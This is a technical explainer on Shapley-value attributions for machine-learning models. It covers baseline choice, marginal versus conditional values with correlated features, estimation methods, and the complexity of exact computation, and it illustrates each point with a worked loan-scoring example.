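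A poorly chosen background can also conceal what a model does. Another of Merrick and Taly's examples, adapted from Datta and colleagues, is a removal firm's hiring model that recommends only men who are good at lifting. Half of the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women who do not. The two requirements have the same role in the model, but for a man who lifts well and scores 1, the marginal Shapley values are 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting. The value for being male is low because it gets credit only in comparisons with women, where it gets 0.5, and women are a tenth of the background. An auditor who sees 0.05 might conclude that sex hardly matters, even though the model never recommends a woman. Using only the women as the background gives 0.5 for each feature.

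In medicine, it often makes sense to compare a person with similar people. Chen, Lundberg and Lee explained a model's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within fifteen years. When they compared him with the general population, his age and sex received much of the credit. When they compared him with other older men, the effect of sex disappeared and age mattered less, but his physical activity mattered much more, since older men are less active than the population as a whole. They suggest grouping people by characteristics they cannot change, such as age and sex, and taking the baselines from the person's own group. This suits a patient who wants to know what is unusual about his habits. It would be a bad choice for an audit of discrimination, because it removes the effect of sex.

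One can also ignore the data and draw values for absent features at random from their whole range, with every value equally likely. Merrick and Taly tried this on a model that predicts which adults earn more than $50,000 a year. For a well-educated person with a surprisingly low prediction, nearly all the attribution went to capital gains (−0.79, compared with −0.03 when the baselines came from the data). More than 90% of people in the data, including this person, have no capital gains. Nearly every randomly generated baseline has some, so the explanation compares this person almost entirely with hypothetical people who have capital gains.

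Even a well-chosen background can produce a misleading mean attribution. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had a mean attribution of only 3 for a prediction of 210 rentals, but it had the largest attribution of any feature in more than 60% of the comparisons with individual baselines. Its attributions were spread widely on both sides of zero and largely cancelled out. Merrick and Taly therefore recommend checking the spread before relying on a mean, or clustering the baselines that give similar attributions and reporting each cluster separately.

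Kumar and colleagues warn that an attribution does not tell an applicant what a particular change would achieve, even when the references are people who got what the applicant wanted. Suppose the lender approves scores of 50 or more and refuses an applicant with a low income and a clean record, who scores 30. If the references are the two kinds of approved applicant in equal numbers, income gets −45 and the clean record +10. Gaining a high income would raise the applicant's score by 50, not 45.

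*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of replacing absent features in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts. The zero baseline did best on a standard automated test, which removes features in order of attributed importance and measures how fast the model loses certainty. But the odds that a reviewer called its explanations clear were 43% lower than average. Drawing each absent feature's value separately from the data raised those odds by 52%. None of the eight methods made the reviewers' decisions reliably more accurate. The study therefore gives a reason to avoid zero baselines when people have to read the explanations, but little reason to think that a better baseline leads to better decisions.

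### How many baselines are enough?

The background dataset could be the whole training set, but every additional baseline means more runs of the model. Analysts usually take a sample, and their attributions then vary with the rows they happen to draw. Because marginal Shapley values are averages, the usual formula for the uncertainty of a mean applies. If a feature's baseline Shapley values have the mean $\bar{\phi}$ and the standard deviation $s$ across $m$ randomly drawn baselines, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

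$$\bar{\phi} \pm \frac{1.96\,s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Making the interval ten times narrower takes a hundred times as many baselines. For the bicycle model, a sample of 100 baselines gave an interval of −36 to 15 for the hour of the day, so even the sign was unknown. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. Merrick and Taly note that the official version of KernelSHAP, a widely used estimator, then displayed a warning when users supplied more than 100 baselines.

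Chen and colleagues consider random sampling safe for a large background. If the background is small, they suggest k-means clustering, which divides the data into groups of similar cases, so that the baselines cover the data better. The formula above assumes random draws, so it does not apply to baselines chosen by clustering.

### Probability or log-odds

Many classifiers compute log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, and then convert them into a probability $p$. An analyst can explain either number, but because the conversion is not linear, the two define different games.

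Suppose a model gives the baseline applicant a 10% chance of repaying, which is odds of 1 to 9. A high income multiplies the odds by 9, and a clean record multiplies them by 3. The chance is then 50% with the income alone, 25% with the record alone and 75% with both. On the log-odds scale the effects add up, so income gets $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ and the record gets $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, half as much. On the probability scale, income adds 40 percentage points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so it gets the average, 45 points. The record gets 20, which is less than half as much. Converting to probabilities has created an interaction between the two features that is absent on the log-odds scale.

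With several baselines, even the sign of an attribution can differ between the probability and log-odds scales. Take a model with a single feature, an explained prediction of 0.30, and two baselines with predictions of 0.01 and 0.80. The baselines' average probability is 0.405, so the feature gets −0.105. In log-odds, the explained prediction is −0.85 and the baselines' average is −1.60, so the feature gets +0.76.

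Chen, Lundberg and Lee observe that people without technical training often find probabilities easier to understand. Log-odds have an advantage for models such as logistic regression, whose effects add up on that scale, because one feature's attribution does not depend on the other features. But log-odds magnify differences between very small probabilities. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is about as large in log-odds as a rise from 50% to 91%. This may be right for a rare disease but wrong for a lender whose losses depend on the number of defaults.

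### What an explanation has to state

Researchers still disagree about the best default. *Shapley in Context* (2026), on the explanation of financial texts, uses baseline Shapley values because they preserve the axioms its authors consider essential. Chen and colleagues advise against a single fixed baseline because the choice is hard to justify. Their alternative requires a background dataset, and that choice must also be justified, but a dataset such as "all accepted applicants" is easier to describe and defend than a row of zeros.

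There is more agreement on reporting. *OperatorSHAP* recommends publishing the baseline with the attributions, because maps from different baselines may be uncorrelated. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist that includes the baseline. The checklist also covers the exact output explained (such as a probability or log-odds), the value function, the number of reference samples and the sampling error. They do not consider it a defect that attributions change with the baseline, but they fault researchers who do not name their baseline or who present results that depend on it as the only correct ones.

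Their own example describes a credit-risk model explained with an exact algorithm and 1,000 reference samples from the training data, and reports "no sampling error". That is true for those 1,000 rows. But if the rows represent a larger training set, a different 1,000 would give somewhat different attributions, and the report should include a confidence interval for that variation.

A complete statement about the loan applicant would read, "Income contributed 22.5 points and the clean record 12.5 points to the difference between the applicant's score of 80 and the average of 45. These are exact marginal Shapley values of the score, calculated against a background of four equally common types of applicant."

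## What happens when the features are correlated?

The lender's formula ignores the applicant's postcode, so the postcode's attribution has been zero against every baseline. Suppose, however, that postcode and income always go together in the data, so that $c = a$ for every applicant. Income and repayment record are still independent, and each is 1 for half of the applicants. Marginal Shapley values fill in an absent income without regard to the postcode, whereas conditional Shapley values infer it from the postcode when the postcode is known.

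### Two games from one model

Conditional Shapley values, which some writers call "observational", are the Shapley values of the game

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

where $X$ is a random case from the data and $x$ is the explained input. The payoff of $S$ is the model's average output over the cases that share the explained input's values for the features in $S$. This is Lundberg and Lee's original definition of SHAP values.

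For the applicant with the values (1,1,1), the two definitions give these payoffs:

| Known features ($S$) | Marginal $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 45 | 45 |
| a | 65 | 65 |
| b | 55 | 55 |
| c | 45 | 65 |
| a, b | 80 | 80 |
| a, c | 65 | 65 |
| b, c | 55 | 80 |
| a, b, c | 80 | 80 |

The columns differ only in the two rows where the postcode is known and the income is not. When the clean record and the postcode are known, the marginal payoff averages over both incomes, giving (30 + 80)/2 = 55. The conditional payoff is 80, because every applicant with that postcode has a high income.

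| | Income | Clean record | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 22.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 10.83 | 13.33 | 10.83 |
| Conditional, postcode not listed | 22.5 | 12.5 | – |

In the conditional game, income and postcode are interchangeable. Whichever of the two comes first adds 20 or 25 points and the other adds nothing, so they get equal shares. The clean record adds 10 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes after either of the other two. With three features it comes first in a third of the orders, compared with half without the postcode, so its average rises from 12.5 to 13.33 and is now higher than income's.

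Both sets of attributions add up to 35 and satisfy all of Shapley's axioms. The postcode is a null player in the marginal game, but in the conditional game it raises the payoff from 45 to 65 by itself. Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions agree when the features are independent, which is why dropping the postcode removes the difference.

### Credit for features that the model ignores

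Conditional values can give credit to a feature the model never uses, which is the usual objection to them. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with the model $f = y^2$ and a second feature, $x$, that the model ignores. In nearly all of their data, $x = 1$ and $y$ is 1 or 2 equally often, so the average output is about 2.5. They explain the output of 25 for a rare case with $x = 5$ and $y = 5$. No other case has a 5 for either feature, so knowing one value identifies the case. Whichever feature is added first therefore gets the whole difference of 22.5, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 11.25.

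Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression. They had fitted it with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and the model did not use seven of the ten features. All seven still received conditional attributions. They warn that someone checking a model's fairness could wrongly conclude from such attributions that the model is sensitive to a feature it was built to exclude.

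The conditional Shapley value of a feature that the model doesn't use grows with its correlation to the features the model does use. Suppose the model is $2x_1$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are normally distributed with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$. If both features are 1 in the explained input, knowing $x_2$ alone raises the expected output from 0 to $2\rho$, while knowing it after $x_1$ adds nothing. The conditional value of $x_2$ is the average of these two changes, $\rho$, and $x_1$ gets the remaining $2 - \rho$. At a correlation of 0.5, $x_2$ gets 0.5 and $x_1$ gets 1.5, and as the correlation approaches 1, both values approach 1. The marginal values are 0 for $x_2$ and 2 for $x_1$ at every correlation.

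Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* with American health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, then computed Shapley values for those four features and body mass index. The marginal values for body mass index were zero because the model didn't use it. The conditional values were nonzero, and including body mass index reduced the importance of the other features.

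The dependence of the attributions on which features are listed is a second and perhaps more serious problem. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with features A and B, and add a feature C that is an exact copy of B. The model's output stays the same for every real case, but the attributions of A and B both change, and the new shares of B and C don't add up to B's old share. In the loan example, likewise, income and postcode together get 21.67 points, where income alone had 22.5. Kumar and colleagues point out that if B were a sensitive attribute and C a harmless-looking one that matched it perfectly, two fairness audits of the same model could report different results because only one of them listed C.

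More copies dilute the credit further. If the lender's file held ten identical columns for income, each would get about 2 points and the clean repayment record would get 14.5, so a reader of the ranking would think that the record mattered most by far. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) formally proves this kind of dilution and argues that it rules out conditional values as a reliable way to explain malware detectors. The features that such detectors extract from program files are often repeated or linked through the file's structure.

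The choice of list also explains Sundararajan and Najmi's objection that conditional values are not additive. They add a second model, $f = x$, to their first, and the attributions for the sum do not match the sum of the attributions. But they list only $y$ as a feature of the first model and only $x$ as a feature of the second. If both features are listed for every model, $x$ gets 11.25 and 2 in the separate models and 13.25 in the combined one, as additivity requires.

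### Inputs that no real case produces

Marginal values avoid these problems, but computing them requires running the model on inputs that cannot occur. To find the marginal payoff of {b, c}, the analyst has to score an applicant who has a low income and a high earner's postcode, and no such applicant exists. This does no harm with the lender's formula, because it ignores the postcode, but a trained model may behave unpredictably on such an input.

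Kumar and colleagues give a case where nearly every substituted value is impossible. An analyst has a dataset with two independent features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and adds their product, $X_3 = X_1X_2$, as a third. To calculate the marginal payoff of the first two features, the analyst keeps their values and draws the third from other cases, so it almost never equals the product. The model saw no such inputs in training, so its outputs for them are weak evidence of what it learned from the data. Kumar and colleagues add that someone can exploit the payoff's dependence on these outputs to make a biased model look fair.

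Two models can also agree on every real case and still have different marginal values. Suppose a second lender uses the formula

$$f^* = 20 + 70a + 10b + 20ab - 40c$$

Since $c = a$ for every applicant, the extra 40 points for income and the 40-point penalty for postcode cancel, and each applicant gets the same score from both lenders. The marginal values under the second formula are 42.5 for income, 12.5 for the clean record and −20 for the postcode. The conditional values are 10.83, 13.33 and 10.83 under both formulas, because they depend only on the scores of real applicants.

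Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues make the general version of this argument in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020). Correlated data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, which they call the data manifold, and any model can be rewritten in many ways that change its outputs only outside that part. They see no reason for an explanation to depend on which version the analyst has. The argument is persuasive if the correlation is certain to last. But if the postcodes change and a person with a low income and a clean record moves into one of the listed areas, the first lender will give that person 30 points and the second −10. Marginal values, unlike conditional values, reveal this difference in advance.

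For complex models, though, the behaviour outside the data may be an accident of training that nobody will ever encounter. Frye and colleagues tested how much this matters on artificial outlier-detection data with 20 features per case. In normal cases, all 20 were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In outliers, the first five were noisy readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a type of outlier detector, separated the two groups with 100% accuracy. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if the five altered features received the five largest attributions.

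By this standard, a quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong when there was very little noise, and two thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. The error rate of the conditional explanations was far lower. The marginal method combines features from cases with different hidden values, so it creates new outliers during the calculation and compares the explained case with them. (The test favoured conditional values in one respect. Frye and colleagues had generated the data themselves, so they could sample from the true conditional distributions, which analysts normally have to estimate.)

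### Explaining the model or the data

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two definitions a catch-22. Chen, Janizek and colleagues reply that each definition suits a different purpose. Marginal values are "true to the model" because they describe how the model's output responds to each input, while conditional values are "true to the data" because they describe how informative each feature is about the output, whether or not the model uses it.

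They support the first half of this claim with a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by their Shapley values and then changed as many as ten of them, one after another, to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much more when they followed the marginal ranking than when they followed the conditional one. This was almost inevitable, because the marginal values of a linear model are exactly the changes that the test measures. Still, the result shows that an applicant who followed the conditional ranking could waste effort on features that have no effect on the score.

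The second half of the claim rests on gene activity in leukaemia patients. Chen, Janizek and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and added up their activity, plus noise, to create an artificial drug response. They fitted a Lasso model to predict this response and ranked the genes by average attribution. At every position in the list, the conditional ranking had found more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking. When several genes are closely correlated, the Lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, and it may keep the wrong one. Conditional values spread the credit over the whole group, so a biologist choosing genes for further tests is less likely to miss the right one. An alternative is to replace the Lasso with Elastic Net, a form of regression that keeps correlated features together. The model then spreads the credit, so marginal values reflect the correlations too.

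Frye and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the link between conditional values and the data. If a model's predicted probabilities are perfectly accurate, the conditional payoff becomes

$$v(S) = p(y \mid x_S)$$

the probability of the outcome $y$ given the known features. They checked this with a random forest that predicted whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They trained a new forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the conditional values of the original forest.

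However, the model does not appear in the formula. Two perfectly accurate models would have the same conditional values even if they used different features, so these values cannot help anyone choose between the models or find a fault in either. Chen, Covert and colleagues, in their 2022 survey, recommend marginal values for debugging because they can distinguish a model that uses weight from one that uses body mass index.

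Conditional values, unlike marginal values, can be used to detect proxies. If a lender removes a protected attribute from a model but keeps features that correlate with it, the attribute's marginal value is zero, but its conditional value usually is not, which alerts an auditor to the link. The size of the conditional value is harder to interpret because it depends on which other features are listed. In the loan example, the postcode gets 10.83 if income is also listed and 22.5 if it is not. Chen, Janizek and colleagues acknowledge other ways to find proxies, such as checking the correlations.

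Another option is to treat closely related features as one player. If income and postcode enter together, the values that replace them when they are absent come from the same applicant, so no impossible inputs arise. The pair gets 22.5 points and the clean record 12.5 under both definitions and for both lenders' formulas. However, the explanation no longer separates income from postcode, which is a drawback if an auditor wants to know about the postcode. Most datasets also have weaker correlations across many features, and these do not divide neatly into groups.

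The effect of this choice depends on the data. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) compares the two kinds of sampling for its own method of separating a feature's standalone effect from its interactions. The conditional version draws replacement values from similar cases. The study measures agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Kendall's $\tau$ ranged from 0.80–0.82 for insurance data to 0.47–0.58 for Californian house prices, where latitude and longitude are strongly correlated. The study keeps marginal sampling as its default and recommends reporting both results when correlations are strong. This is sensible if the report also explains what each result means.

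### Estimating the conditional distribution

Analysts can compute marginal values using only a set of background cases. For conditional values, they need the distribution of the absent features given the known ones for every subset of features, and they rarely know any of these distributions.

The simplest estimate averages the model's output over the cases in the data that match the known values exactly. This fails for continuous features because hardly any cases match. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which perhaps nobody else in the data shares. If no value in the explained input occurs anywhere else, then knowing any single feature identifies the case, and all features get equal attributions whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi found that a tiny amount of noise would have this effect on their diabetes data. They tried accepting near matches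 instead, but the attributions then depended on how near a match had to be.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, developed several better estimates. The first assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution. The absent features then also have a normal distribution once the others are known. If only feature $i$ is known, the expected value of an absent feature $j$ is

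$$m_j + r\,\frac{s_j}{s_i}\,(x_i - m_i)$$

where $m$ stands for a feature's average, $s$ for its standard deviation and $r$ for the correlation between the two features. The formula starts from the ordinary average of $j$ and shifts it according to how far $i$ is from its own average and how strongly the two are correlated. With several known features, a matrix version of the formula takes all the correlations into account together. The analyst estimates the averages and correlations from the training data, draws values from the resulting distribution and averages the model's output over them. A variant, the Gaussian copula, keeps each feature's own distribution and assumes normality only for the way the features depend on one another.

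Their empirical method makes no such assumption. It gives each training case a weight of

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $D$ is the distance between that case and the explained input on the known features. The output is then a weighted average, with absent values from similar cases counting most. A small $\sigma$ restricts the average to a few close neighbours, which makes it erratic. A very large $\sigma$ gives all cases the same weight and produces marginal values. The method works well when only about three features or fewer are known, since close neighbours become scarce as the number grows. Aas and colleagues therefore also combined it with the Gaussian or copula method for the larger subsets.

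Aas and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data where they could calculate the true conditional values. With a linear model and three normally distributed features, all of the methods were more accurate than KernelSHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05. They conclude that KernelSHAP can give completely wrong answers for dependent features, which is correct if one wants conditional values, as they do. But the version they tested fills in absent features independently of the known ones, so it estimates marginal values, and their criticism doesn't apply to those estimates.

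Frye and colleagues used neural networks for more complex data, in two ways. In the first, they trained a generative model, a variational autoencoder, to produce realistic values for the absent features. An analyst can reuse it to explain any predictive model for the same data. In the second, they trained a surrogate, a network that learns to predict the original model's output from only some of the features. The surrogate must be retrained for each model, but it estimates the payoff directly and needed about a tenth as many model evaluations in their experiments.

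To compare methods on real data, where the true payoffs are unknown, they measured the average squared difference between the model's output and the estimated payoff $v(S)$. The true conditional expectation has the lowest possible error on this measure, although the error is not zero, because part of the input cannot fully determine the output. On the drug data, the lowest achievable error was 0.0436. The surrogate came to 0.0441, the generative model to 0.0536 and marginal sampling to 0.0634. (One version of the tree algorithm TreeSHAP is also meant to account for dependence, but its results on these data were closer to the marginal values.)

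A more accurate but slower option is to train a separate regression model for every subset of features, each predicting the original model's output from that subset alone. With 14 features, this means more than 16,000 models. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid this training by using TabPFN, a neural network that its developers had already trained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. TabPFN takes a table of examples and a set of new cases, and predicts the outcomes for the new cases in one pass. For each subset, they gave it the columns for those features, with the original model's outputs as the outcomes to predict.

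The first simulations used eight normally distributed features with four levels of correlation, with 1,000 cases for training and 250 for explanation. The Gaussian and similar methods were the most accurate, as expected when their assumption is true, but they did notably worse when the data followed a different distribution. TabPFN was the most accurate regression method, and it also beat the generative models at the two higher levels of correlation.

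On real data, they compared the methods on five prediction tasks with between 7 and 14 features, using the error measure of Frye and colleagues. TabPFN had the lowest error on three of them. On one of these, predicting the age of abalone, its error was 3.3% lower than that of the best earlier method, and the running time fell from about 12 hours to 4 minutes. On the largest task, TabPFN took 3 days and a tree-based method took 35, but TabPFN's error was slightly higher. The times are not strictly comparable, because TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the earlier methods ran on ordinary processors.

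TabPFN was less accurate than tree-based regression on the two tasks where the explained model was built from decision trees, whose output changes in steps. This fits earlier advice to estimate the payoffs with a model similar to the one being explained. Olsen and Christensen also found that using TabPFN as a single surrogate, with the absent columns marked as missing, was generally less accurate than running it separately for each subset of the features, so the best approach still has to go through every subset.

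## Why is exact computation hard?

The loan score has three features, so computing its Shapley values exactly took eight payoffs. Each further feature doubles the number of payoffs, because every subset can either include the new feature or leave it out. For marginal values, computing each payoff means running the model once for every case in the background dataset. The table assumes 1,000 background cases and a computer that runs the model a million times a second.

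| Features | Subsets | Model runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 million | 1 second |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 1.05 billion | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 1.07 trillion | 12 days |
| 40 | 1.10 trillion | 1.10 quadrillion | 35 years |

These times are for a single prediction, although the same payoffs can be used for all of its features. Going through every order of arrival would be far slower, since 20 features have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders.

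### What the count does not prove

An analyst who can run a model but knows nothing about how it works needs the payoff of every subset to calculate Shapley values exactly. Changing the payoff of a single subset changes the Shapley values, and the analyst cannot detect that change from the other payoffs.

Knowing a model's structure may allow a shortcut. The formula given earlier for linear models needs 30 multiplications for 30 features, instead of a trillion model runs. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists exact algorithms for several other kinds of model, including decision trees, Gaussian processes and some graph neural networks. The size of the sum is therefore a poor guide to the difficulty of the problem, and a claim that a type of model has no shortcut needs a proof.

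Theorists show that computing Shapley values exactly is hard by proving that a fast method would also solve a problem that almost everyone believes has no fast solution. "Fast" here means in polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The comparison problems usually belong to a class called #P, which consists of problems about counting solutions. The standard example is counting the ways to assign true or false to the variables of a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. Counting the solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist, which is the kind of question that defines the better-known class NP. A problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in #P.

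### From attributions to averages and back

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, give a short argument that connects Shapley values to counting. Take a model with $n$ yes-or-no features that outputs 1 or 0, and suppose that all $2^n$ inputs are equally likely. By efficiency, the attributions add up to the output minus the average output. The average output is the share of inputs for which the model outputs 1, so

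$$\text{number of inputs with output 1} = 2^n \left( f(x) - \sum_i \phi_i \right)$$

In the "1 OR 1" example, each of the two values had an attribution of 1/8, so the formula gives 4 × (1 − 1/4) = 3. This is correct, since three of the four inputs make the expression true. Anyone who could compute the attributions quickly for every logical formula could therefore also count solutions quickly.

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) proves the converse for independent features. If we can quickly compute a model's expected output for any choice of the features' probabilities, we can also quickly compute its Shapley values. Marginal and conditional values agree for independent features, so the theorem covers both. The loan score can illustrate the proof's three steps, with income and repayment record as its two features, each equal to 1 with probability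 1/2.

The first step groups the subsets by size. A subset's weight in Shapley's formula depends only on how many members it has, so it is enough to know $V_k$, the total payoff of all subsets with $k$ members, for each $k$. This replaces $2^n$ unknown payoffs with $n + 1$ unknown totals.

The second step tilts the probabilities towards the explained input. Choose a number $z$ and toss a biased coin for each feature. With probability $z/(1+z)$ the feature takes the explained input's value, and otherwise it takes a random value as usual. The features that the coin fixes form a random subset, and any particular subset of size $k$ comes up with probability $z^k/(1+z)^n$. The expected output $E_z$ under this procedure is thus a weighted average of the payoffs:

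$$(1+z)^n E_z = V_0 + zV_1 + z^2V_2 + \dots + z^nV_n$$

The features are still independent after the tilt. A feature that had the explained value with probability $p$ now has it with probability $(p+z)/(1+z)$, so the method for computing expected outputs still applies.

The third step repeats this for $n + 1$ values of $z$ and solves the resulting linear equations. For the loan score, $z = 0$, 1 and 2 raise the probability of each 1 from 1/2 to 3/4 and then 5/6, and the expected scores are 45, 61.25 and 67.22. Multiplying them by 1, 4 and 9 gives

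$$V_0 = 45, \qquad V_0 + V_1 + V_2 = 245, \qquad V_0 + 2V_1 + 4V_2 = 605$$

The solution is 45, 120 and 80. The 120 is the sum of the payoffs for income alone (65) and the record alone (55).

To find income's share, we apply the procedure to the remaining features twice, first with income fixed at high and then at low. With a high income, the payoffs are 65 for the empty set and 80 for the record. With a low income, they are 25 and 30. When income is absent, it is high half the time, so revealing a high income raises the payoff by half the gap between the two cases, which is 20 points without the record and 25 with it. The average is 22.5, the marginal Shapley value found earlier. For a model with 30 features, each attribution takes 60 expected outputs instead of a billion payoffs.

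The proof shows what is possible, but it is not a practical method, because solving equations of this kind magnifies rounding errors. It also requires the payoffs to be averages of one function. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (2026) notes that the equivalence does not hold for Shapley values in general, and uses separate arguments to prove hardness for other games.

### Where the average is easy to find

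The theorem reduces computing Shapley values to the simpler problem of computing a model's expected output. For a linear regression, this is the output for the average input. In a decision tree, every input ends at exactly one leaf, so the expected output is the sum of the leaf values, each weighted by the probability of reaching that leaf. That probability is the product of the probabilities along the path to the leaf. The expected output of a sum of trees is the sum of their expected outputs. If the features are independent, a computer can therefore find the Shapley values of all these models in polynomial time.

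Logistic regression adds up weighted features, as linear regression does, and then converts the total into a probability with an S-shaped curve. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing its expected probability is #P-hard, even if every feature is an independent fair coin toss. They start from the problem of counting the ways to divide a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. If the weights are large, the S-curve is almost a step, so the average probability is almost exactly the share of inputs whose total exceeds a threshold. Moving the threshold slightly and comparing the two shares gives the number of inputs whose total equals a given value, and with the right value this is the number of equal divisions.

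Exact attributions for the same model are easy to compute if the analyst explains its log-odds, which are just the weighted sum. So the choice between probabilities and log-odds, which changed the attributions earlier, can also determine whether anyone can compute them exactly.

Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, found a similar divide in generalized additive models, which add up a separate function of each feature. When the features are independent and each has a fixed number of possible values, the Shapley values of the sum take polynomial time to compute, but the problem becomes #P-hard if a threshold converts the sum into a yes-or-no decision. Exact computation is still feasible when the contributions are coarse. For example, if 30 features each contribute a whole number of points from 0 to 100, the total has only 3,001 possible values, and a program can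 work out the probability of each by adding one feature at a time. This method fails when the contributions have many digits, because the number of possible totals can double with every feature. Rounding a scorecard to whole points can therefore greatly reduce the computation needed to explain its decisions.

### What dependence between features changes

When features depend on one another, conditional Shapley values can be hard to compute even for a model that returns one of its inputs. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove this for naive Bayes distributions, in which all the other features depend on one central feature and are independent of each other once its value is known.

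Conditional Shapley values can be hard to compute even for a model that only reports whether an applicant has a high income. This happens when the applicant's other features all depend on income but are independent of one another once income is known. If only some of these other features are known, the conditional payoff is the probability of a high income given their values. Each known feature multiplies the odds of a high income by a fixed factor, and so adds a term to the log-odds. The payoff is the logistic function of the resulting sum, which creates the same difficulty as logistic regression, but here the difficulty comes from dependence in the data. Marginal Shapley values avoid it because income gets all the credit and every other feature is a null player.

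*Beyond Shapley* (2026) shows that the obstacle also disappears for asymmetric Shapley values, which put causes before their effects. If income causes the other entries, it comes first in every permitted order, and the remaining features are independent once income is known. Under naive Bayes, asymmetric values take polynomial time for exactly the types of model whose ordinary Shapley values take polynomial time with independent features.

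The other hardness result concerns the empirical distribution, in which the rows of a dataset are the only possible cases and are equally likely. Each conditional payoff is then an average over the matching rows. Computing one takes a single pass through the data, and so does computing the expected output. But the Shapley values are #P-hard to compute, again even for a model that returns a single feature. Different subsets of features select different groups of rows, and the number of distinct groups can grow exponentially.

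One version of TreeSHAP, the fast algorithm for decision trees that Lundberg and colleagues described in 2020, is meant to compute conditional values using a distribution that the tree itself defines. Van den Broeck and colleagues give an example where its result is wrong, and their theorem implies that no correction could make it both exact and fast on every tree unless #P-hard problems have fast solutions.

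Marginal Shapley values are easy to compute for trees. With a single baseline, each absent feature has only one possible value, so the features are trivially independent and a tree's Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time. Marginal values are averages of these baseline values, so a background of 1,000 rows requires 1,000 such computations. Conditional values can't be split up this way, because the rows to average over depend on which features are present. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) credits TreeSHAP with solving the marginal problem on a dataset in polynomial time.

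### A map of the combinations

Marzouk and colleagues classified combinations of model, distribution and value function. The table combines their results with those of Van den Broeck and colleagues. "Hard" means that no polynomial-time method exists if a widely believed conjecture, such as P ≠ NP, is true.

| Model and output | Single baseline | Independent features | Marginal, on a dataset | Conditional, on a dataset |
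|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
| Decision tree | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
| Sum or average of trees | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
| Majority vote of trees | hard | hard | hard | hard |
| Neural network with sigmoid units | hard | hard | hard | hard |

In the first three rows, the difficulty of exact computation depends on the value function. Marzouk and colleagues extend the polynomial-time results for marginal values to hidden Markov models, in which a chain of unobserved states generates the features. Computing conditional values under these distributions is #P-hard.

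In the last two rows, exact computation is hard even with a single baseline. The proof for voting trees starts with any logical formula made of $m$ clauses that must all be true, where each clause links three variables or their negations with "or". Each clause gets one small tree, which votes yes if the clause is true and an extra feature is switched on. Another $m - 1$ trees always vote no, so a majority of the $2m - 1$ trees votes yes only if every clause tree does. The explained input is all ones and the baseline is all zeros, so each subset of the other features corresponds to one assignment of the variables. The extra feature therefore has a positive Shapley value if some assignment satisfies the formula, and a value of zero otherwise. Computing that value thus determines whether the formula can be satisfied, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

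*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) shows that, when features are independent, Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for an ensemble with any fixed number of trees. The exponent grows with the number of trees, so this result helps with three trees but hardly at all with 500.

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) shows that limiting the width of a binarized neural network, whose weights and internal signals are all either −1 or +1, makes marginal Shapley values easier to compute. Limiting the depth does not help, since the problem is already hard with one hidden layer. The paper's method takes time proportional to $R^W$ times a polynomial, where $W$ is the number of neurons in the widest layer and $R$ is a bound on the neurons' firing thresholds. With $R = 10$, a width of 5 gives a factor of 100,000, while a width of 50 gives 10⁵⁰. Most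 networks in use are much too wide to benefit.

### Tractable circuits and the limits of approximation

Arenas and colleagues found a large class of yes-or-no classifiers whose exact Shapley values can be computed quickly when the features are independent. These classifiers are circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with two restrictions. The inputs of an AND gate must depend on separate features, so that their probabilities multiply. The inputs of an OR gate must never be true together, so that their probabilities add. Decision trees with yes-or-no outputs are a special case. The algorithm goes through the circuit once, from the inputs to the output, and stores the total payoff for every subset size at each gate. These are the same totals as in the proof above, so the algorithm doesn't need the repeated tilting.

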